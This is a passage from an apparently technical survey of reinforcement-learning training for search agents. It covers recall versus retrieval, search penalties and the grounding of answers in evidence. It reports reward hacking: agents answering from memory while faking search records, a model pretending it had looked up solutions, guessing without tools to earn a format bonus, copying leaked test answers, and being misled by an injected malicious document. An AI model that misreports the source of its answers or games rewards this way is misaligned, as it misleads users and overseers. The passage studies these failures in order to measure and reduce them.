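On BrowseComp, filtering out irrelevant results helps about as much as improving the queries, so irrelevant text was causing the agent to miss answers. Doing both adds 6.8 points, more than the sum of the separate gains. On the Chinese set, filtering alone hurts performance. Chen and colleagues suggest that filtering can't reliably make up for poor queries.

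The rewriter first imitated rewrites by GPT-5.2 and then trained with PPO on a search-step reward. The reward is highest when the new queries find a needed name or fact that the agent's own queries missed, and negative when they miss one that the agent's queries found. On BrowseComp, PPO training raised WebSailor's accuracy from 15.6% to 17.6%. The share of queries whose results the filter threw out entirely fell from 71% to 39%.

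## Answering from memory when the reward cannot tell the difference

An agent that writes better queries may still not take its answer from the documents it retrieves. It keeps its parametric memory throughout training, and a correct answer earns the same outcome reward whether the agent remembered it or read it in a document.

### Why the credit is the same

The table shows another invented GRPO group for the Hield question, whose answer is the Sacramento Kings.

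| Rollout | What the model did | Searches | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Searched for the player, read Hield's name, searched for Hield and read the team | 2 | 1 | +0.5 |
| B | Answered from memory | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
| C | Searched, got pages about the Diamond Head volcano, and answered from memory | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| D | Remembered Hield and the Kings, searched for both names, and found a page that agreed | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
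| E | Made the same searches as A, but copied Hield's college team | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Rollouts A to D all get the same advantage, but only A found the answer by searching. In B the model never searched, in C it searched but did not use the results, and in D it searched only to confirm an answer it already had. E contains the same two good queries as A, and its penalty is four times as large as A's gain, so on balance training on this group discourages the queries that led A to the answer.

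Groups in which guesses fail have the opposite effect. Over many groups, the result depends on which behavior succeeds more often, but the calculation does not take into account where an answer came from.

PPO scores each part of a rollout separately, but it can't distinguish reading from remembering either. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 0.9 once the right page is in the context, and 0.4 after the pages about the volcano. In a correct rollout, the text that follows has an advantage of 0.1 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, so a successful recall gets more credit than careful reading. A failed recall gets −0.4, so the advantages for recall average out to zero over many rollouts if the critic is accurate.

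### When recall beats searching

Let *m* be the probability that the model answers a question correctly from memory, and *s* the probability that it answers correctly by searching. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, these are also the expected rewards, so training favors answering from memory whenever *m* > *s*.

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Zheng and colleagues measured an average token F1 of 26.4% for a model that answered from memory and 24.4% for one that first read the results of a single search. Token F1 is also DeepResearcher's training reward, so on these questions answering from memory would have earned slightly more reward than searching once. On PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, the scores were 17.0% from memory and 46.9% with search.

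Averages hide differences between questions. Suppose half the training questions are about famous subjects, where *m* is 0.9 and *s* is only 0.7 because search results sometimes mislead the model. The other half are about obscure subjects, where *m* is 0.05 and *s* is 0.5. Always searching earns an average reward of 0.6 and never searching earns 0.475, but answering from memory about famous subjects and searching for the rest earns 0.7. An outcome reward favors this mixture, which many users would also want.

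However, *s* measures how well the model searches now, not how well it could learn to search. Suppose that early in training *m* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.1 because the model writes poor queries, but practice could raise *s* to 0.6. Training then favors recall, so the model searches less and gets fewer chances to improve. When Song and colleagues left out R1-Searcher's first stage, their Llama model stopped searching, which fits this pattern.

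### When this is reward hacking

Whether answering from memory counts as reward hacking depends on the task. Recall is faster than searching when the user only wants a correct answer about a fact that doesn't change. But if the developer wants an agent that can find information missing from its training data, recall raises the reward without teaching that skill.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) made a similar distinction for mathematics and science problems. They call a correct solution a hack if a shortcut replaces the step that the problem is meant to test and the reasoning doesn't establish the answer independently. The same technique can therefore be legitimate in one case and a hack in another. Citing a known theorem as a starting point is legitimate, but recalling an answer and checking only that it fits some of the conditions is a hack, because other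 answers might fit them too.

By this standard, rollout B is a hack only if the question was meant to test searching. Rollout D is legitimate if the pages it found state both that Hield was the tournament's most valuable player and that he plays for the Kings. If they confirm only his team, D has assumed that he won the award, and the pages would list the same team for him even if someone else had won it.

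Rollout C is the most misleading of the three, because its record of a search suggests evidence that doesn't exist. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) introduced the term "tool-call hacking" for this kind of failure in search agents.

Such shortcuts are hard to spot even in a complete transcript. Ren and colleagues had specialists label 300 solutions. Their automatic judge, a panel of language models, detected only 61% of the hacks the specialists found, and 44% of those in chemistry. The most common chemistry hack was to guess an answer, often from memory, and check it only loosely.

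### What outcome rewards did to a medical agent

The clearest evidence that outcome rewards can cause this comes from medicine. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate about 38,000 example rollouts, filtered for correct answers and for claims supported by the retrieved documents, and then trained it with GRPO. In one version, the reward depended only on the final answer, although the agent first had to write an evidence summary that cited a retrieved document for every claim.

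Outcome-only training raised average accuracy on four sets of medical exam questions from 69.6% to 74.6%, but it also raised the share of claims that had no citation, or cited a document that didn't support them, from 16.5% to 31.8%. GPT-5.5 judged the claims, and it agreed with physicians on 91% of a sample of 300. With a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy also rose, from 73.5% to 77.8%, while the share of unsupported claims rose from 15.2% to 30.5%.

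A real pair of rollouts resembles the invented table. The question was which first treatment is best for a man with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes who had once had a heart attack. Two versions of the agent correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin, so both would earn full credit for accuracy.

The version trained only with the outcome reward looked up one guideline, then added two claims from memory, including that empagliflozin cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a large trial. The trial found a 14% reduction in those events, and the 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The version trained with both outcome and evidence rewards looked up the trial and reported the figure correctly.

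Chen and colleagues replaced the search results during testing to find out how much the agents relied on their documents. In one condition the agent received documents retrieved for other questions, and in another only a note that the search had found nothing relevant. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Normal documents | Documents for other questions | No documents |
|---|---|---|---|
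| Imitation only | 69.6 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | 74.6 | 69.4 | 67.8 |
| Imitation, then outcome and evidence rewards | 75.1 | 58.5 | 54.6 |

The outcome reward added 4.9 points over imitation alone when the agent had its documents and 9.9 points when it had none. Much of what the agent learned from the reward therefore had nothing to do with reading documents.

Chen and colleagues emphasise the fall from the first column to the second, which was 5.2 points for the outcome-only agent and 16.6 for the agent with the evidence reward. These falls are approximate because the replacement test used 800 questions, while the scores in the first column equal the averages over the full test sets. The exact figure in the first row, 69.64%, isn't a possible score on 800 questions. Comparisons within a column aren't affected.

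When the documents were irrelevant, the outcome-only agent was right 10.9 points more often than the agent with the evidence reward, which a user whose search fails would prefer. Ignoring irrelevant documents is a fault only if the agent also ignores relevant documents that contradict its memory, and this test included no such documents.

### What leading agents already know

The medical agent is small and was tested on multiple-choice questions. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports tests of much larger models on harder questions. The researchers first turned off all tools and gave each of six models four attempts at every question in four test sets. On average, the models answered 38.9% of questions correctly at least once. Kimi K2.6 reached 62.0% on the Chinese BrowseComp-ZH.

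They then let the models search a fixed document collection after removing everything that supported the right answer, which left irrelevant and misleading documents. The first two columns of the table compare these results with answering from memory. In those columns, a question counts as correct if any of the four attempts was right. The last two columns give average accuracy with live web search, on the BrowseComp test and on a new test of recent facts. All figures are percentages.

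| Model | Memory only | Search, evidence removed | BrowseComp, web search | *LiveBrowseComp*, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 | 59.0 | 28.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 | 68.0 | 33.9 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 | 60.4 | 28.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 | 60.6 | 30.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 | 62.4 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 | 61.4 | 38.3 |

Every model did worse with a useless search engine than with none. The researchers conclude that the agents mainly use search to confirm their own guesses and go wrong when the results don't confirm them.

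Alternatively, misleading documents may have led the models to abandon correct answers, and a model that used up its search budget or declined to answer would also have scored zero. By contrast, the outcome-only medical agent mostly kept its remembered answers when its documents were useless, so a large memory doesn't always lead to the same behavior.

The search records support the idea of confirmation more directly. For every model, the key information in more than half of the queries first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result, and this share passed 60% late in the search. When a search returned a document that supported the answer, the four models in this analysis used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time. Some guessing is unavoidable on BrowseComp, though, because its questions describe a thing through vague clues, and proposing a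 candidate is often the quickest way to begin.

The new test, LiveBrowseComp, contains 335 questions that people wrote about obscure events from the previous 90 days. Without search, each of the 11 models in the main comparison got fewer than 2% right. With search, they scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, which was 13.8 to 35.8 points below their BrowseComp scores. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, which doesn't match the paper's results. On BrowseComp, the agents answered many questions correctly within a few searches, but these quick successes mostly disappeared on the new test.

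People who could use only web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions don't seem to be harder in themselves. Memory probably explains much of the drop in the models' scores, but not all of it. MiniMax M2.5 answered almost twice as many questions from memory as GLM 5.1, yet its score fell by 32.4 points, slightly less than GLM 5.1's 34.1. The models also ranked broadly similarly on the two tests, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

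These experiments also can't show that outcome rewards caused the habit, because the researchers tested finished models without varying their training.

### What developers report

Some developers describe the problem in their own systems. The report on *Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun Team, 2026), an open model with 196 billion parameters, mentions that the model tended to claim it had access to a search engine or pretend it had looked up a solution online. The developers tried to reduce this when they cleaned their programming data, but they give no figures for how often it happened.

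*Rufus-Air* (2026), another open model, was trained with a reward meant to prevent this problem. The reward originally included a small bonus for putting the final answer in the required format, but the model learned to get the bonus by guessing without using any tools. The developers removed the bonus and now give the search agent a positive reward only if at least two of its tool calls succeed.

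This rule would deny the reward to rollouts B, C and D in the first table, but C and D could get it back with one more pointless search. The developers acknowledge that the rule checks whether the calls ran, not whether the answer depends on the results, and they audit rollouts to look for remembered answers.

### Removing questions the model can already answer

Another approach is to filter the questions and keep the reward unchanged. For DeepResearcher, Zheng and colleagues sampled ten answers to each candidate question from the base model with search turned off, and dropped the question if any answer contained the reference answer.

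The filter reliably removes well-known facts but lets through many that the model recalls only some of the time. If the model answers a question correctly from memory with probability *p*, the question survives with probability (1 − *p*)^10. Training then used 16 rollouts per question, so if all of them relied on memory, at least one would be correct with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^16.

| Chance of a right answer from memory | Question passes the filter | At least one of 16 rollouts recalls the answer |
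|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 15% |
| 5% | 60% | 56% |
| 10% | 35% | 81% |
| 20% | 11% | 97% |
| 50% | 0.1% | almost 100% |

If one of 16 rollouts recalls the answer and the other 15 score 0, the successful rollout's advantage under GRPO is +3.9. Training therefore very strongly reinforces lucky recall on the questions that filtering misses.

The last row points to a different problem. A model can guess the right answer about half the time when a question asks for yes or no, or for a choice between two names. The filter therefore removes nearly all such questions, whether or not the model has memorized the facts. It also misses correct answers worded differently from the reference.

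The filter tests only complete answers. If a model remembers that Hield won the award but doesn't know his team, the question passes, and the model still has no reason to look up the first step.

Reinforcement learning improved Jin and colleagues' model even without a search engine, so a model may also learn during training to recall facts that it failed to produce when Zheng and colleagues filtered the questions.

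Zheng and colleagues don't report results for an agent trained without the filter, so its effect on search behavior is unknown. They also didn't apply it to their test sets. On TriviaQA, the judge accepted 48.2% of answers from a model without search, so some of DeepResearcher's 85.0% there may well come from memory.

The StepFun Team used a stronger model for the same purpose, dropping search questions that DeepSeek-R1 could solve without tools. This removes more questions, but it tests DeepSeek-R1's memory instead of that of Step 3.5 Flash, the model being trained. Step 3.5 Flash probably knows some facts that DeepSeek-R1 doesn't, because its base model answered 31.6% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly, compared with 26% to 27% for two later DeepSeek base models.

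Answering from memory can also distort test results. Cai, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, removed 256 of their 4,125 test questions because their agent had answered them without sending a query. They also had a mid-sized model write the final answers, because a stronger one might produce them from memory. Removing those questions does not exclude cases in which the agent searches but ignores the results and answers from memory.

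### New, invented and altered facts

Questions about recent events almost completely prevent models from answering from memory, as the scores below 2% show, but only until later models train on pages about the same events.

Such questions are also expensive, because people have to write and check each one. Only one clue in each needs to be recent, so the answer can be older. One sample question starts from a software flaw disclosed in 2026, but its answer is 2020, the year of a similar flaw in an email marketing tool. An agent that can't find the page could still guess the year.

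Invented facts, like those in SearchGym's fictional world, don't go out of date, and a correct answer about them can come only from the documents or from a guess. But an agent trained on them gets no practice deciding when its memory is good enough, a skill it needs to answer questions about the real world.

A developer could also alter real documents. If the developer changes Hield's page to say that he plays for the Boston Celtics, and changes the reference answer to match, an answer from memory scores 0 and an answer from the page scores 1. But this rewards the agent for believing whatever it reads, even when its memory is right and the page is wrong. The developer would also have to change every other page that mentions his team, or the agent could find the true answer and get no reward for it.

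### Test answers on the web

An agent with web access can also score well by finding test questions together with their answers, because public test sets circulate on data-sharing sites, exam-preparation pages and forums. This is called search-time contamination. It raises the score when search is turned on, which looks like search skill, although the agent has only copied the answers.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaked test material in the rollouts of Tongyi Deep Research, an open search agent, on six medical test sets. They distinguished search results that only point to a test set, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. On MedMCQA, an older set of Indian entrance exam questions, the agent opened a page with both the question and its answer for 507 of 2,089 questions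 (24%) and answered about 95% of those correctly.

In the 39 MedQA cases where the agent found a leaked answer, its current answer was correct 7.7% of the time just before it found the leak and 89.7% of the time one turn later. The first figure is a little misleading because Wang and colleagues counted the agent as wrong if it had not yet proposed an answer.

The effect on overall scores is less clear. Wang and colleagues' largest estimate is about 4 points, on 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. They compared the score on all the questions with the score on those that showed no sign of contamination, which may be easier or harder than the full set. On MedMCQA, the score was higher on the questions that showed no sign of contamination.

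Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so these leaks can't have raised its score much. Even without leaks, a test that the model can answer almost entirely from memory can't measure how well it searches.

The same thing could happen in training. An agent that trains on the live web with questions from public datasets, as DeepResearcher did, would earn the full reward for finding a page that lists the question with its answer, and training would then encourage it to look for such pages. Wang and colleagues studied only testing, for which they recommend that all agents search the same closed collection of documents, that companies publish complete search records, and that owners restrict access to the test sets.

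Restricting search to a closed collection doesn't settle what counts as a leak. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search mainly curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research, opened no leaked pages for MedQA. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, Wang and colleagues measured a leakage rate of 78%. But a good researcher would also find the study that a question is about.

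## Deciding whether to search at all

Under-search means answering from memory when memory isn't good enough, and over-search means searching for something the model already knows. The same agent can do both.

### Measuring the decision

Measuring over-search requires knowing what the agent could have answered without searching. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the 7B Search-R1 model on the usual seven test sets. Whenever the model searched, they asked it the same question again with a prompt that allowed it to use only its own knowledge. The table gives the share of questions in each category.

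| | Memory gives the right answer | Memory gives a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent doesn't search | Good decision: 0% | Under-search: 0% |
| Agent searches | Over-search: 27.6% | Good decision: 72.4% |

Search-R1 searched on every question, including the 27.6% it could answer from memory.

Lin and colleagues use such a table to compute a decision score, an F1 score for spotting questions that need no search. Precision *P* is the share of unsearched questions that the agent answers correctly from memory. Recall *R* is the share of questions answerable from memory that the agent answers without searching. The score is 2PR / (P + R), which is 0 for Search-R1.

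This result is consistent with the evidence that outcome rewards encourage answering from memory, because an agent can search every time and still answer from memory when the passages are useless. Searching doesn't reduce the reward, so the agent loses nothing by always doing it. The decision score records only whether the agent sent a query, not where the answer came from.

In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed this habit develop during training. They trained an agent with an outcome reward alone, and by about step 50 almost every rollout included a search. Their main measure, the question-level over-search ratio, is the share of questions the agent can answer from memory but searches on anyway. It was 100% for all three models they trained this way.

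Redundant searches, which the agent makes after it has already found enough evidence, rose to about half of all searches during training but made up only 13% to 16% on the test sets.

Neither measure is much use without accuracy, because an agent that never searches can get respectable results on both. Its over-search ratio is a perfect 0%, and its recall of 100% raises its decision score. Its precision is 27.6%, so the formula gives a decision score of 43%, although Lin and colleagues' table lists 27.6%.

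### Paying for fewer searches

R1-Searcher++, the successor to R1-Searcher, rewards the model for getting by with fewer searches. Song and colleagues first trained it to imitate about 800 of its own successful rollouts, which marked whether each piece of information came from memory or from a search. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer of at most ten words, a penalty of 2 for bad formatting, and a group reward:

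r_group = min(2σ², η) for the correct rollout with the fewest searches, and 0 for the others

Here σ is the standard deviation of the number of searches across the rollouts on one question, and η is a cap. If four correct rollouts made 0, 1, 1 and 2 searches, σ² is 0.5. The rollout without a search earns a bonus of 1, if the cap allows it, and so gets twice the reward of the others, even if its answer was a lucky guess.

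A second addition trains the model to memorize what it finds. A helper model rewrites the documents from correct rollouts as reasoning that needs no search, and the agent learns to reproduce this text. Song and colleagues justify this by assuming that retrieved knowledge is "entirely correct", which is risky even for Wikipedia.

The table compares three 7B agents on HotpotQA and gives their averages over four multi-hop sets. A model judge marked the answers.

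| Agent | HotpotQA, correct (%) | HotpotQA, searches | Four sets, correct (%) | Four sets, searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 62.2 | 3.12 | 48.6 | 3.42 |
| R1-Searcher | 62.2 | 2.18 | 52.9 | 2.30 |
| R1-Searcher++ | 64.2 | 1.44 | 55.2 | 1.61 |

R1-Searcher++ makes fewer searches than Search-R1 and is at least as accurate, but its two additions explain only part of the reduction. Without either addition, the agent made 1.92 searches per question on Bamboogle, compared with 1.74 for the full method and 3.25 for Search-R1. The reduction also depends on who measures the baseline. For Search-R1 agents built on the same 7B instruct model, Tang and colleagues counted 1.19 searches per HotpotQA question, while Song and colleagues counted 3.12.

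*OTC* (2025) introduces a method that multiplies the reward for a correct answer by an efficiency factor. The factor depends on *n*, the fewest searches with which the model has solved that question during training. A rollout with *n* searches gets the full reward, and extra searches reduce it. If *n* is 0, a rollout with *m* searches gets

cos( mπ / (2m + c) )

where *c* is a constant. With *c* = 3, for example, one search leaves 81% of the reward and three leave 50%. A wrong answer earns 0 however few searches it took.

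The weak point is *n*, because one lucky guess sets it to 0, and every later search on that question then reduces the reward. *CARE-PO* (2026) also criticizes the method's reference point for drifting as the model changes.

OTC cut tool calls by up to 68.3% and raised tool productivity by up to 215.4%, at comparable accuracy. *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, the conference version of the OTC paper, defines tool productivity as the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls. This ratio can rise while accuracy falls. In Lin and colleagues' tests of 3B agents, a simple search penalty almost doubled it, from about 0.23 correct answers per search to 0.43, while exact match fell from 38.1% to 33.2%.

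### How a small penalty stops the searching

That penalty subtracted 0.05 from the reward of a correct answer for each search. If a model has a 30% chance of being right from memory and a 50% chance after one search, the expected rewards are 0.30 and 0.475, so searching still has the higher expected reward.

Because GRPO normalizes rewards within each group of rollouts, even a small search penalty can produce large advantages. Suppose all four rollouts on an easy question are correct, two of them without a search and two with one. Under the plain outcome reward, all four advantages are zero. With a penalty of 0.05, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.95 and 0.95, the mean is 0.975 and the standard deviation is 0.025. The advantages are then +1 for the rollouts that didn't search and −1 for those that did, the same as if the two that searched had given wrong answers. A penalty of 0.25 gives the same advantages.

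Easy questions therefore push strongly against searching, while questions so hard that every rollout fails don't push back.

Lin and colleagues don't make this calculation, but their results fit it. Raising the penalty from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered searches per question only from 0.77 to 0.67. Exact match fell from 33.2% to 32.1%, yet the decision score rose from 47.3% to 48.7% because the agent skipped searching on more of the questions it could already answer.

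They also tested the agents on questions that nobody knows the answer to, so memory can't be enough. The agent with the 0.05 penalty searched on only 43.3% of them, compared with 98.5% for Search-R1.

Tang and colleagues got worse results with a fixed penalty. Searches dropped sharply, accuracy stayed lower than with the outcome reward, and training collapsed at around step 250. According to *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), a strong penalty early in training can stop a model from trying its tools at all, before it has learned what they are good for.

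### Tying the reward to what the model knows

A better reward would discourage searching only when memory is enough. *Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning for Efficient Adaptive Search Agent* (2025) introduced IKEA, an agent meant to use its own knowledge first and search only beyond it. Its reward gives a small bonus for a correct answer with few searches and a smaller one for having searched when the answer is wrong. With a limit of three searches, the values are:

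| Rollout | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, no search | 1.20 |
| Correct, one search | 1.13 |
| Correct, three searches | 1.00 |
| Wrong, with any search | 0.05 |
| Wrong, no search | 0 |
| Bad format | −1 |

If memory and one search are equally likely to give the right answer, searching earns more reward when that likelihood is below 43%, and answering from memory earns more above it. This gives the model a reason to search when it is probably wrong, which the simple penalty does not.

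The mix of training questions also affects how often an agent searches. IKEA's training set had equal numbers of easy questions, which the untrained model could usually answer from memory, and hard ones. Training only on easy questions made the agent search much less, and training only on hard ones made it search much more. DeepResearcher's filter against memorized answers therefore also removes the questions on which the agent could learn that a search is unnecessary.

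β-GRPO uses the model's certainty instead. It takes the probability of the least likely token in the search queries as a measure of confidence, and pays for a correct answer only if that confidence is above a threshold. Its developers report that a 3B model scored 4% higher on exact match than strong baselines, with 1.21% fewer over-searches and 7.33% fewer under-searches. The method discourages vague queries, but confidence in a query isn't the same as needing it. A model can be quite sure how to look up something it already knows.

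AdaSearch trains the decision to search separately from answering. In the first stage, the model answers each question under two prompts, one that allows only memory and one that allows searching, and each answer is rewarded for exact match. Lin and colleagues then sample several memory-only answers to each training question and label the question "yes", meaning the model's knowledge is sufficient, if at least half of them contain the reference answer. In the second stage, the model reasons about whether its knowledge is sufficient and earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label. Neither stage's reward depends on the number of searches. At test time, the model first gives its verdict, then receives the memory-only prompt if the verdict is "yes" and the search prompt otherwise.

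Lin and colleagues compared these methods on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the same balanced training questions. All figures are percentages except the number of searches.

| Training | Exact match | Decision score | Correct when not searching | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1 | 0.1 | – | 1.64 |
| Fixed penalty of 0.05 | 33.2 | 47.3 | 36.1 | 0.77 |
| IKEA | 35.3 | 47.7 | 45.0 | 0.88 |
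| AdaSearch | 36.0 | 54.0 | 45.1 | 1.08 |

AdaSearch has the best decision score and loses the least accuracy. But when it decides its own knowledge is sufficient, it is wrong more often than right.

When Lin and colleagues used a stricter label, which required 90% of the sampled answers to be correct, accuracy on questions the agent answered without searching rose to 55.9%, and overall exact match rose to 36.8%. The decision score fell to 46.2% because the agent searched for more things it knew. A developer who tuned for the decision score would therefore have picked a less accurate agent.

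### A boundary that moves during training

A label made before training can become outdated. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. SAAS therefore measures it again as the model changes. For each question, the current model makes four attempts with search switched off and four with it on:

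- If at least two of the memory-only attempts succeed, each search in a correct rollout costs 0.05.
- If none of them succeeds but a search attempt does, only searches beyond the smallest number that led to a correct answer cost 0.05.
- In all other cases, searching costs nothing.

Requiring two correct answers out of four is a loose standard. A model that answers a question correctly 30% of the time meets it in 35% of groups of four, and training then discourages searching on that question.

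Tang and colleagues use a two-stage curriculum to keep the model from abandoning search. The first stage rewards only the token F1 of the answer, and the second adds penalties for searching once validation scores stop improving. With the penalties active from the start, the 3B agent made 0.95 searches per question and answered 40.9% correctly, compared with 1.13 searches and 45.8% for the full method. When the curriculum was kept but the model's knowledge was judged only once, before training, the agent answered 42.8% correctly.

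Tang and colleagues also trained each model with the outcome reward alone. A model judge marked the answers, and the table gives averages over the seven test sets.

| Model | Outcome reward: correct (%) | Searches | SAAS: correct (%) | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5 | 2.26 | 45.8 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6 | 2.21 | 52.8 | 1.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2 | 2.94 | 48.7 | 0.97 |

SAAS cuts searches by half or nearly half and loses 0.7 to 1.5 points of accuracy. With the 7B model, most of the loss is on multi-hop questions. Accuracy hardly changed on the three single-document sets, but it fell from 57.6% to 53.6% on HotpotQA and from 49.2% to 45.9% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The agent averaged only 0.96 searches on HotpotQA, whose questions need two documents. It had started to under-search, which the over-search ratios don't measure.

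*Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Gungordu et al., 2026) uses a different curriculum, based on advice. During training, a program estimates how useful each batch of search results is. It inserts a message telling the model to stop if several searches in a row bring little, or to search once more if the model tries to finish while the results are still useful and its confidence in the reference answer is low. Unlike a search penalty, this advice discourages stopping too early as well as searching too much. The messages become rarer and finally disappear, so the model has to work without them. A 3B agent scored 41.1% exact match when trained with the advice and 38.0% without it.

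### Is less searching the right goal?

Searches cost money and take time. At the price Lin and colleagues use, $5 per 1,000 Google queries, AdaSearch saves about $2.80 per 1,000 questions compared with Search-R1 but answers about 21 fewer correctly. Few users would accept that loss of accuracy for the money alone, although AdaSearch also responds about 20% faster. The saving matters more to a company answering millions of easy questions than to someone doing research.

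Unneeded searches can also expose an agent to harmful pages. Lin and colleagues put a malicious document at the top of the first search result. The attack succeeded on 91.7% of questions with Search-R1, which searched on 97% of them, and on 76.7% with AdaSearch, which searched on 80%. If the attack can work only after a search, it succeeded on about 95% of the questions each agent searched on, so AdaSearch encountered the document less often but was just as easy to mislead when it did.

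The main drawback of skipping a search is that the user has no page to check the answer against. An explicit verdict such as AdaSearch's at least tells the user whether the answer came from a search or from memory. The prompt in *SOAR* (2026) goes further and has the agent write down what it remembers separately from what it found, then label its source as internal or external. Such labels help only if they are accurate, and they don't make a remembered fact any easier to verify. The answers AdaSearch gives without searching are also wrong more than half the time.

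The measures count searches made to check an answer as unnecessary. DeepResearcher's developers presented it as a skill when the model found an answer and searched again to confirm it, but the second search is redundant by Tang and colleagues' definition.

Memory also goes out of date, and closed-book tests don't catch this because they compare the model's answer with an old reference. In the 2018 data, Buddy Hield plays for the Sacramento Kings, so if a model remembers this, the question is counted as one that needs no search. Hield left the Kings in 2022, so an agent that answered from memory today would be wrong, even though the test counts skipping the search as correct. R1-Searcher++ makes the problem worse by deliberately storing what it reads in its weights, which don't change when the page is corrected.

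Whether a search is needed therefore depends on the fact as well as the model. Skipping a search is much safer for the year the Eiffel Tower was completed than for a player's current team, even if the model is equally confident in both answers. None of the rewards above distinguishes between these cases.

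## Whether answers rest on the retrieved documents

An agent can search whenever it should and still give an answer that its documents don't support. An answer has *evidence support* if a careful reader could conclude from the retrieved documents that it answers the question, accepting the documents as true and using no other knowledge of the subject. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) developed a two-stage procedure for human raters to judge the similar question of whether a text's sources support what it states.

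Documents can support an answer together even if none of them does so alone. For example, it takes both the tournament's page and Buddy Hield's page to support the answer "Sacramento Kings". The definition of support also doesn't require the documents to be correct.

### Support and correctness

The table gives an invented example of each combination for the Hield question.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
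|---|---|---|
| **Documents support it** | The agent reads that Hield won the award and plays for the Kings, and answers "Sacramento Kings" | The agent finds an article from 2016, when Hield played for the New Orleans Pelicans, and names that team |
| **Documents don't support it** | The agent gets pages about the Diamond Head volcano and remembers "Sacramento Kings" | The agent gets the same pages and guesses "Golden State Warriors" |

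An outcome reward depends on whether an answer is correct, not on whether the retrieved documents support it. Correct answers without support are fairly common even in agents whose training discourages them. In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent partly to rely on its documents, then had people check the correct answers it gave after searching. The documents supported 84.2% of these answers, leaving about one in six unsupported.

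An agent can reach similar accuracy with search services that differ widely in the evidence they return. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) compares three commercial search services on 100 hard questions, using the same agent policy. The agent got 25, 25 and 26 questions right, but its first search returned supporting evidence for 24%, 12% and 9% of the 100 questions. Later searches and opened pages may have provided more evidence, so these figures don't measure how many answers lacked support.

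A single quality score that combines correctness and factual support can also hide a rise in unsupported claims. In the MedAgent-R1 study, outcome training nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 rate the agents on five qualities, including correctness and factual support, and the average rating rose from 3.42 to 3.65 out of 5 after the same training.

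### Stating, using and causing

An answer that the retrieved documents fully support may still not have come from them. A document may state the answer, the agent may use the document in its written reasoning, and the document may have caused the agent to give that answer, but these don't always happen together.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that says so. It may have taken the answer from the page, or it may have already known the answer and then picked a page that agreed. The output is the same either way, so a reader can't tell from it which happened.

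A document can also lead an agent to the answer without stating it. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes an agent that had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. One passage named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. Without it, the agent would not have known whose party to look up. But if an agent has already read that Lingle is a Republican, another page stating her party does not change its answer.

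Each relation needs its own test. Comparing the answer with the documents shows whether they state it. Comparing the written reasoning with the documents shows whether the reasoning uses them, at least on paper. To find out whether a document caused the answer, someone has to change or remove it and run the agent again. (Switching search off shows only whether memory could have been enough.)

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran a deletion test on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, using a Qwen2.5-7B agent that had no search training. They removed each document the agent had read, one at a time, and replayed the rest of the rollout. A combined score measured how each removal affected the final answer, the next query and the number of turns. Of 23,322 documents, 36% helped the agent by this score but were no use to a model that saw only that document and the question.

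That figure probably overstates how many documents the agent needed. Removing any text can change the rest of a rollout, and on average the agent's answers scored about 2 points higher in token F1 without the deleted document.

Wallat and colleagues tested the citations of Command R+, which its developer trained to answer with citations. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it without any context to a different document, and asked the question again. When the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if that document was random and in 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited. The model apparently attached many citations by matching words, though the answer itself may still have come from the original document.

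### Three links in a rollout

The most detailed check of search agents trained with outcome rewards compares parts of the rollout with each other. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, developed it together with VERITAS, a method that also uses such checks as training rewards. They measure three links:

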